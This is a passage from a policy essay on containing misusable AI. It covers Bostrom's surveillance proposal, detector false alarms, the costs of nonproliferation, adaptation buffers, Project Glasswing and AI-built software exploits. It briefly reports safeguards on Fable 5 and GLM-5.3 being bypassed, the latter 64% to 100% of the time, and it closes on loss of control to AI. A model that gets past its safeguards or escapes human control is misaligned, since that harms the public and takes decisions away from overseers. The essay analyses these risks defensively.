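Bostrom argued that some future invention might by default destroy civilization. In his view, a world where almost anyone could cause mass destruction would need two protections. Preventive policing would have to stop, with extremely high reliability, anyone who began preparing an attack. Global governance would have to make every country police its people this way and keep countries from attacking each other. A state that refused because it valued privacy would shelter attackers, as a failed state can shelter pirates.

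Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer at a "patriot monitoring station", who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

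Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reports that Bostrom suggested such a system in a conversation with the head of TED. But he told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The paper describes what general protection would require if the world is vulnerable, and leaves open whether that protection would be worth having. He worries that better surveillance could protect tyrants from rebellion, and that a world government with a terrible ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. People might also become blandly conventional if they believed that everything they did was recorded.

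Some evidence supports this last worry. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth, even though reading them was legal, according to a study by the legal scholar Jon Penney. Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue in a Guardian op-ed, described in Citizen Lab's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), that AI will make the effect much worse, and that it could hold back social progress as well as democracy.

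A government could build such a system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom considers this because a dangerous discovery might leave too little time to build one afterwards. He admits that it would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to approve any use of the system.

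This would still be poor protection against governments themselves. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people, so stronger social control might make such wars worse.

### Why the burden grows

No government proposes the panopticon for AI, but milder controls could move toward it as dangerous capabilities become cheaper. Toner imagines a world where bombs need less and less uranium, so inspectors who begin by monitoring a few enrichment plants end up monitoring landowners. She thinks a serious attempt to indefinitely prevent the spread of misusable AI would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging".

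Containment could become more intrusive as a technology gets cheaper. Suppose ten organisations can afford to train a model with some dangerous skill, and each year the cost falls to a third and the number that can afford it triples as a result. There would be 270 such organisations after three years, about 7,300 after six and 590,000 after ten. An agency able to inspect 500 organisations could cover all of them for three years, but only 7% of them by the sixth. To keep up, it would have to replace inspections with automatic, constant monitoring, for example inside every chip.

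A government could try to stop the cost from falling instead. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would do this by banning some research into better algorithms. That might keep down the number of people under surveillance, but it would restrict scientists' freedom to work and publish.

Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay the release of new capabilities by a year or two. A short delay restricts freedom much less, since the controls can end before they have to cover everyone. She urges these people to say so plainly, because others in the AI safety movement have argued for totalitarian surveillance.

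### What a 99% accurate detector would do

Watching more people also means accusing more innocent ones. Suppose an AI company has 1 million users, 10 of whom are planning an attack. Its detector flags 99% of attackers and clears 99% of everyone else. It will flag

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 innocent people

and

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 attackers.

Even though the detector is right 99% of the time, only about one flagged person in a thousand is an attacker, because attackers are so rare. Most flagged DNA orders are false alarms for the same reason.

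Bostrom thinks that if attackers had already destroyed a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A government that jailed everyone this detector flagged would jail ten times as many innocent people per plotter. To bring that down to a hundred, the detector would have to clear 99.9% of innocent users.

A second check would help a lot if it were as accurate as the detector and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's. About 100 innocent people and 10 attackers would still be flagged. But the mistakes probably would be related, since a vaccine researcher whose questions look suspicious to software may look suspicious to a human reviewer too. Human review also means that a stranger reads private conversations.

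Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. A less helpful answer is a nuisance, but a police raid can ruin someone's life. The attackers can avoid the company's detector by switching to an open-weight model on their own computer. Innocent users have less reason to switch, so they would bear most of the errors.

### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

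Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, propose a way to judge how much justification a restriction needs. They consider an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it has of three features:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that officials expect, not harm that anyone has demonstrated.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers and honest users of a tool that criminals might misuse.
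- It bypasses normal governance, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

Kapoor and Narayanan think precaution can still be justified, but that it should require stronger reasons with each additional feature, and even stronger reasons if a less restrictive measure would work. The ratings below are rough and are not theirs.

| Measure | Precautionary? | Burdens people not responsible? | Bypasses normal governance? |
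|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecuting someone for building a biological weapon | No | No | No |
| California's law on frontier AI | Yes | Yes, a few large developers | No |
| American chip export controls | Yes | Yes, chip companies and foreign buyers | Partly |
| The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models | Mostly | Yes, every customer | Yes |
| Bostrom's panopticon | Yes | Yes, everyone | Depends on how a country adopts it |

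Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls a modest intervention, because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports. They also consider voluntary testing before release mild, but they worry about the restrictions that come later. If open-weight models match restricted ones within months, a government determined to maintain nonproliferation will have to restrict open-weight models too, and then online access to capable closed ones. That would require licences and continuing control over what researchers may publish. The next powerful dual-use technology would bring the same demands, so the government's new powers would tend to become permanent.

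They therefore ask supporters of such controls to say how far the controls should go, such as whether to require approval for every new model or restrict researchers from moving between countries. This is a fair demand, and some proposals partly meet it. Amodei's outline, for example, covers only frontier developers.

But the historical evidence for the prediction that controls will escalate is mixed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that originally would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The American government also gave up most of its controls on encryption. In contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan say that dynamite terrorism led to more FBI surveillance. Legislators, courts and critics had a chance to push back in the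 two cases where restrictions shrank, so bypassing normal governance is perhaps the most worrying of the three features.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) sets a more demanding standard. It argues that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials applied this standard strictly, they could take almost no precautions against new dangers, because experts nearly always disagree about them. People can also reasonably object to others exposing them to risk. The standard is more useful as a reason to prefer measures that people with different views of AI can accept, such as requiring developers to disclose more.

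### Who ends up with the power

Nonproliferation limits a capability to a few holders, which gives them power over everyone else. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) uses the events of last June to argue this.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards. If a request about hacking, biology or chemistry triggered them, an older, weaker model answered and the user was notified. If the safeguards flagged possible distillation, the user got the weaker model without notice. A private company was therefore deciding which questions its best model would answer and, in some cases, whether users knew they had been switched. Researchers were outraged, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too.

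On 12 June Amazon told White House officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the White House imposed export controls covering all foreign nationals. Complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. On 30 June, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls after a review. Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

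A way around a model's safeguards is a legitimate reason for the government to act. But the administration had recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models, and some people suspected a political motive, which outsiders had no good way to confirm or rule out. The Stimson Center points out that other countries also saw how easily Washington could cut off their access, which gives them a reason to choose Chinese models.

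Concentration can also make AI less safe. Kapoor and Narayanan compare it to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, which allowed one worm to infect a huge number of computers. If most products depend on one or two AI models, a flaw in one model will affect every product that uses it. If only a few companies have frontier models, only their employees can study those models closely enough to find some flaws.

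This disagreement is hard to settle by compromise. People who mainly fear a superintelligence escaping control will want a few closely supervised developers, while those who mainly fear people using AI to dominate others will want many developers and wide access. Kapoor and Narayanan hold the second view, but concede that fostering open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. Gardels, in *Containing AI In Open Societies*, wants limits on both the giant companies and the countless small groups that technology empowers. He thinks democracy must be repaired first, because digital media have weakened the public debate in which a free society would choose those limits.

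Containment also deprives legitimate users of useful technology. Safeguards against biological weapons can block vaccine researchers, and safeguards against hacking can block people trying to secure a hospital's network. The Stimson Center adds that users outside the West depend on open models they can adapt cheaply to local needs. Nobody can measure these losses properly, because nobody knows what a refused researcher would have discovered. Officials may therefore give them too little weight, while companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

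### Can the cost be kept down?

One way to limit the loss of freedom is to regulate only the largest developers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, which they expect to mean five to ten American firms. They prefer this to a compute threshold partly because a compute threshold would require regulators to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing that generates training data. It would also give companies a reason to stay just under the limit, and regulators would have to inspect their records closely to catch those that did.

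A spending threshold does not bring more people under regulation as costs fall, so the loss of freedom stays small. But the protection is less durable, because small firms that catch up would escape the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore suits dangers that appear first at the frontier, such as loss of control, much better than it suits terrorism.

Checks could also be designed to preserve privacy. SecureDNA, a free screening system, can check an encrypted DNA order without revealing its contents. Researchers are working on chips that could confirm facts about a training run without revealing the developer's secrets. Toner thinks hardware checks might help to verify an agreement between the United States and China, but is pessimistic about using them against terrorists. In the example with 1 million users, a system that identified only the people it flagged would expose about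 10,000 of them instead of all 1 million. This would greatly improve privacy but would not reduce the number of false alarms. As costs fall, the checks would also have to run on more privately owned machines, and criminals would avoid the machines that had them.

Defenders of containment also say that critics wrongly compare it with today's freedom, when the alternative may be whatever a frightened government does after an attack. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later relied on that law to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014 an independent federal board found no counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference. Bostrom suggests that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much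 worse one built in a crisis.

How far this argument goes depends on the size of the control. Let c be the freedom lost to a control, L the freedom people would lose in a crackdown after an attack, and p and q the chances of an attack without the control and with it. Leaving aside the lives saved, the control is worth having when

(p − q) × L > c.

If a control cuts the chance of an attack over ten years from 10% to 7%, it is worth having only if the crackdown after an attack would be more than 33 times as bad as the control. DNA screening could easily pass that test, but universal surveillance could not, because it would be about as bad as the crackdown. As costs fall, controls on AI models will find the test harder to pass, because they will restrict more people and reduce the risk by less as attackers find other ways to get the capability. Controls on physical steps, such as buying DNA,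 should keep passing for longer, at least until many people have their own synthesizers.

Expiry dates cope best with falling costs, because they end a restriction when it no longer does much good. But legislators may renew the restriction. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed only in 2020. An expiry date that depends on a measurement might be harder to ignore than a calendar date. For example, a restriction on a closed model's hacking skills could end when independent testers found the same skills in an open-weight model, because the restriction would then mostly burden people who obeyed it.

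## If spread can only be delayed, what is the delay worth?

A restriction that expires once an open-weight model catches up can only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. She would rather use these buffers well than try to keep such capabilities out of reach forever.

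Toner gives no formula, but a simple inequality captures the idea. Let W be the warning that defenders get before the first model has a dangerous capability, L the lag between that model and one that anybody can use, and D the time defenders need to prepare. They finish in time if

W + L > D.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that forecasters see a capability coming three months before the first closed model has it, an open-weight model has it six months after that, and hospitals need 24 months to replace their vulnerable equipment. The buffer is then nine months, 15 months less than the hospitals need.

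A buffer that is too short still has some value. If the hospitals start at once and work at a steady rate, they will have replaced 37.5% of the equipment by the end of the nine months. The average machine would then spend 4.7 months open to attack, compared with 12 months without a buffer. But if the hospitals wait six months before starting, the average rises to 9.2 months and most of the benefit is lost. These averages understate the risk a little, because an attacker can look for a hospital that has done nothing.

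Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is for companies to keep their newest models private for a while, as most leading American developers do now, which increases L. This helps only until wide access comes by another route, such as a rival publishing an equally good model or a thief copying the weights. The second is better forecasting, which increases W. Toner thought in 2025 that the evidence on AI helping novices to make known pathogens was already clear enough to start preparing. The trial by Hong and colleagues later found no significant benefit from that year's models, so her warning may have been early, but an early warning gives people time to prepare.

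Defenders can also reduce D. Shortening preparation by a month helps as much as delaying spread by a month, and it doesn't require restricting anyone's access to AI.

### How long defences really take

A software flaw stays dangerous until the developer writes a fix, called a patch, and users install it. Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit (reported in Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). But the security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). If organisations patched at a constant rate, about 95% of the flaws in the Moody's figure would still be unpatched after that week.

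*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) seems to contradict this. In a US government list of 1,656 exploited flaws, the median gap between publication and confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and for 47% of the flaws it was more than a year. Part of the gap is an artefact, because the government started the list only in late 2021 and added many old flaws to it. But attackers do return to old flaws, because so many organisations never fix them. Patching late is therefore much better than not patching.

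Hospitals are among the slowest to adapt. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Almost two months later WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom, used that flaw to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Replacing machines takes far longer than patching them. The FBI warned in 2022 that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years. A hospital that replaces its equipment every 15 years would replace only 5% of it in a nine-month buffer, so replacing it within the 24 months in the example would require a special effort. Moving old machines onto a separate network would usually be quicker.

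The systems that need protection are changing too. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. If so, D may grow while defenders work to reduce it.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort the possible preparations by describing harm from AI as a chain of events. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Export controls and model safeguards work on the start of the chain. Adaptation means accepting that a capability has spread and reducing the harm it does.

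Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. The cyberattack examples in the table are theirs, and the pandemic column applies the same scheme to biology.

| | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders; better detection of intruders | DNA synthesis screening |
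| Defend | AI that finds and patches flaws; networks for sharing information about attacks | Respirators, cleaner air and vaccines |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation | Treatment for the sick; plans to keep food and water flowing |

Modest measures at several points can add up to a large reduction in damage. If avoidance halved the number of attacks, defence halved the share that succeed, and remedies halved the damage from each success, the expected damage would fall to an eighth. The gain would be smaller if the measures could all fail together, for instance because they shared a power supply.

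A government also has to repeat the process as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. They think a society builds resilience, its capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, by getting better at this cycle.

### Delay, detect, defend

In 2022 Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who worries about dangerous DNA assembled from short pieces, published *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a plan for defending against pandemics. He expected that within a decade tens of thousands of people would each be able to start a pandemic alone. In his worst case, someone releases several viruses at once in different airports.

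His measures for delay include DNA synthesis screening and a ban on experiments to identify viruses that could cause a pandemic. He doesn't expect delay to last, and wants governments to use the time to build the other two parts.

To detect outbreaks, Esvelt wants laboratories to sequence all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater and look for anything that is growing exponentially. This could reveal a virus that nobody had thought to test for. If infections double every three days, a system that is ten times as sensitive detects an outbreak about ten days earlier. Most wastewater programmes still test for a list of known pathogens. The American non-profit SecureBio sequences everything in wastewater from a number of US cities, but detecting a rare virus this way takes a lot of expensive sequencing. The method would help most against a virus that spreads for a long time before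 people fall ill, because hospitals would soon notice one that made people ill quickly.

Esvelt's defences are mostly physical, since they have to work before anyone has a vaccine. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. The outbreak shrinks if protective measures block more than two-thirds of this transmission. If respirators blocked half of it and cleaner air blocked 40% of the rest, each case would lead to

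3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

new ones, which is just enough.

Reusable respirators with replaceable filters are cheap and last for years, so governments could buy them for essential workers long before an outbreak. Few have bought enough to cover those workers. When Covid-19 arrived, the US national stockpile held about 1% of the masks officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

Air disinfection is promising but less proven. Far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light, kills airborne microbes and barely penetrates human skin. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, far-UVC lamps reduced airborne bacteria by more than 98%. But the lamps produce some ozone, and there is little evidence from occupied buildings. An Australian trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in care homes, published in 2025, found no significant drop in respiratory infections on its main measure, perhaps because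 residents also caught infections in rooms without lamps.

Vaccines are now quick to design but slow to test, make and distribute. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but Western regulators authorised the first vaccines only in December. Several governments have since adopted a goal of cutting that time to 100 days. Even 100 days would be too slow on its own if infections doubled every three days, because 100 cases would become about 100 million in 60 days. If respirators and cleaner air stretched the doubling time to ten days, there would be only about 100,000 cases when the vaccine arrived on day 100.

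American policy has partly moved the other way. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Scientists can redesign mRNA vaccines faster than any other kind.

### Project Glasswing

The clearest real test of an adaptation buffer so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organizations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic started with about 50 partners and added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

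Defenders' buffer lasted a little under five months. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. After the release, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Most defenders had heard little about Mythos Preview before April, so nearly all of their buffer came from the lag between the two models.

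Companies with large security teams used the time well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first six weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code is public and often depends on volunteer maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes figures showing that by 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to these projects and knew of 97 that had been patched. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) put the totals at 5,087 reported and 629 patched, or 12%. Between those dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years.

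Some of the backlog is not worth fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

The security company VulnCheck gives a much harsher tally. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair, since Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings to anybody who could fix them. The list of fixes is also incomplete. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public figures leave out flaws that partners quietly fixed in their own products. VulnCheck's claim that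 flaws are being found faster than they are fixed is better supported. It also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442. This could mean that the flaws were not very useful to attackers, or that defenders found them first.

There are now too few people to check and fix the flaws being found. By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000, so it launched OSS Scanner, a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft took the opposite approach, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Paying for such work might have achieved more than another month of delay.

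### Two warnings in October

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, before the planned disclosure, and PHP's developers released emergency patches the next day.

Some attackers already knew about the flaws. Amazon later discovered an attempted attack from 17 October, four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that other security companies also saw attempts before the release. Ordinary website operators therefore had no chance to install the patches before the first attempts.

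Many operators then spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked. Deniz (2026), in *php2shell*, describes securing more than 300 websites in 24 hours, largely thanks to a ready-made list of which server ran which version. Deniz is promoting a tool that makes such lists, but keeping one is a sensible and easy way to reduce D. Sites on old versions had a harder time because PHP no longer supported those versions. Meanwhile, a researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server that had been set up as a challenge, with $2,000 in bitcoin as bait.

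Some operators took their sites offline until they could install the patches, according to reports collected in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026). This gave them back some of the time they had lost because of the leak.

Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox fix before users receive it, and that code can reveal the flaw to attackers while users are still exposed. In Epoch AI's study *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 built attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, using only information that was public at the time. It had up to 48 hours for each release, and its fastest attack took 12 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in all, much of it on preparation that a later attacker might not have to repeat. They spent about as much again on Google's Chrome, without success.

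The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on another flaw, which was unpublished. Mozilla fixed it after the researchers reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. But even weekly updates, which Firefox and Chrome now release, can be too slow. If fixes became public evenly through the week and all shipped in the next update, an attacker who needed two days could still attack before the update for about 70% of them. In practice attackers have longer, because some fixes miss the next update and users take time to install updates.

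Keeping source code secret doesn't prevent patches from being turned into attacks. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview produced working attacks from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. A wave of patches like the one Glasswing produced therefore protects people who update quickly but increases the danger for those who don't.

### The case for resilience

Delay helped in 2026, but mainly where someone was ready to use the extra time. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that if nonproliferation can delay a capability's spread by only a few months, preparing for that spread is more urgent than trying to stop it. Nonproliferation depends on a single choke point, so one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it suddenly, and the damage would be worse in a society that had relied on it. Resilience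 spreads the defences out and also works against attackers who don't use AI.

Their main evidence is the history of computer security. When worms began spreading across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, patched faster, and paid people who reported flaws. Fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs until something breaks, have long been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaws. Anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

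The comparison with fuzzers is imperfect because a fuzzer only finds a fault, and a skilled person usually still has to turn it into an attack. GLM-5.3 did both in the Firefox study. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transition was painful, with teenagers taking down major websites, and that hospitals, schools and power grids will be at real risk this time.

Defenders can use AI too. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, wants the United States to supplement export controls and safeguards with "defensive AI". A model trained on normal readings from a power grid could flag an intrusion before it damaged equipment, much as banks already flag suspicious payments. Small utilities and local governments would need tools that work without a team of specialists.

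Kapoor and Narayanan blame politics for governments' failure to invest more in resilience. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a handful of AI companies with an executive order. Restrictions also put the burden on the companies that create the danger, which many people find satisfying, whereas resilience puts more of it on taxpayers, hospitals and software maintainers. They still expect resilience to be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation.

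In November they founded a research organisation, STABL, with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. Its founding essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), calls resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. It also argues that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI improves. This slowness is reassuring about some of AI's effects, but it is a problem for resilience, because the defenders are organisations too. As Kapoor and Narayanan admit in the earlier essay, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

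### When a buffer is not enough

Some institutions adapt so slowly that no realistic delay would be long enough. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act to reduce the harm from smoking after people understood it. A lag of four to seven months, the usual range for hacking, is about long enough to change a company's patching schedule, but not to pass most laws, let alone rebuild a water system.

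In biology, an attacker may keep the advantage even if defenders have better AI. Toner thinks the newest models can protect society from older ones to some extent in some cases, though some people argue they always can. A better model might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people, and one release of a pathogen could be enough to start a pandemic. Equipment that works against any airborne disease is therefore very valuable, because governments can install it before they know what the threat will be.

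A buffer long enough to prepare for any one threat can be too short for several at once. Suppose two dangerous capabilities will both be widely available in 15 months, and each takes a year to prepare for. If the same specialists must prepare for them one after the other, they will finish the second job nine months late. Toner worries about a period of a few years in which governments face several kinds of misuse along with economic disruption and an international crisis, and writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" in that case.

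Toner fears that a new technique could suddenly improve published models. If that happened, the lag would disappear, because attackers would already have the models and defenders would have only whatever warning came before the technique spread.

The inequality also helps explain why Toner exempts loss of control from her argument. An AI smarter than people could be dangerous as soon as its developer ran it, before anyone else had a copy, so L would be zero. That would leave only W, which would depend largely on the developer's own tests. People also have no experience of dealing with machines more capable than themselves, though they have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools.

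Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because doing so seems efficient. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes work until the systems have proved trustworthy, requiring human approval for some decisions, and removing AI systems that decide badly. Those measures could work if people noticed the problem while they could still take the decisions back.
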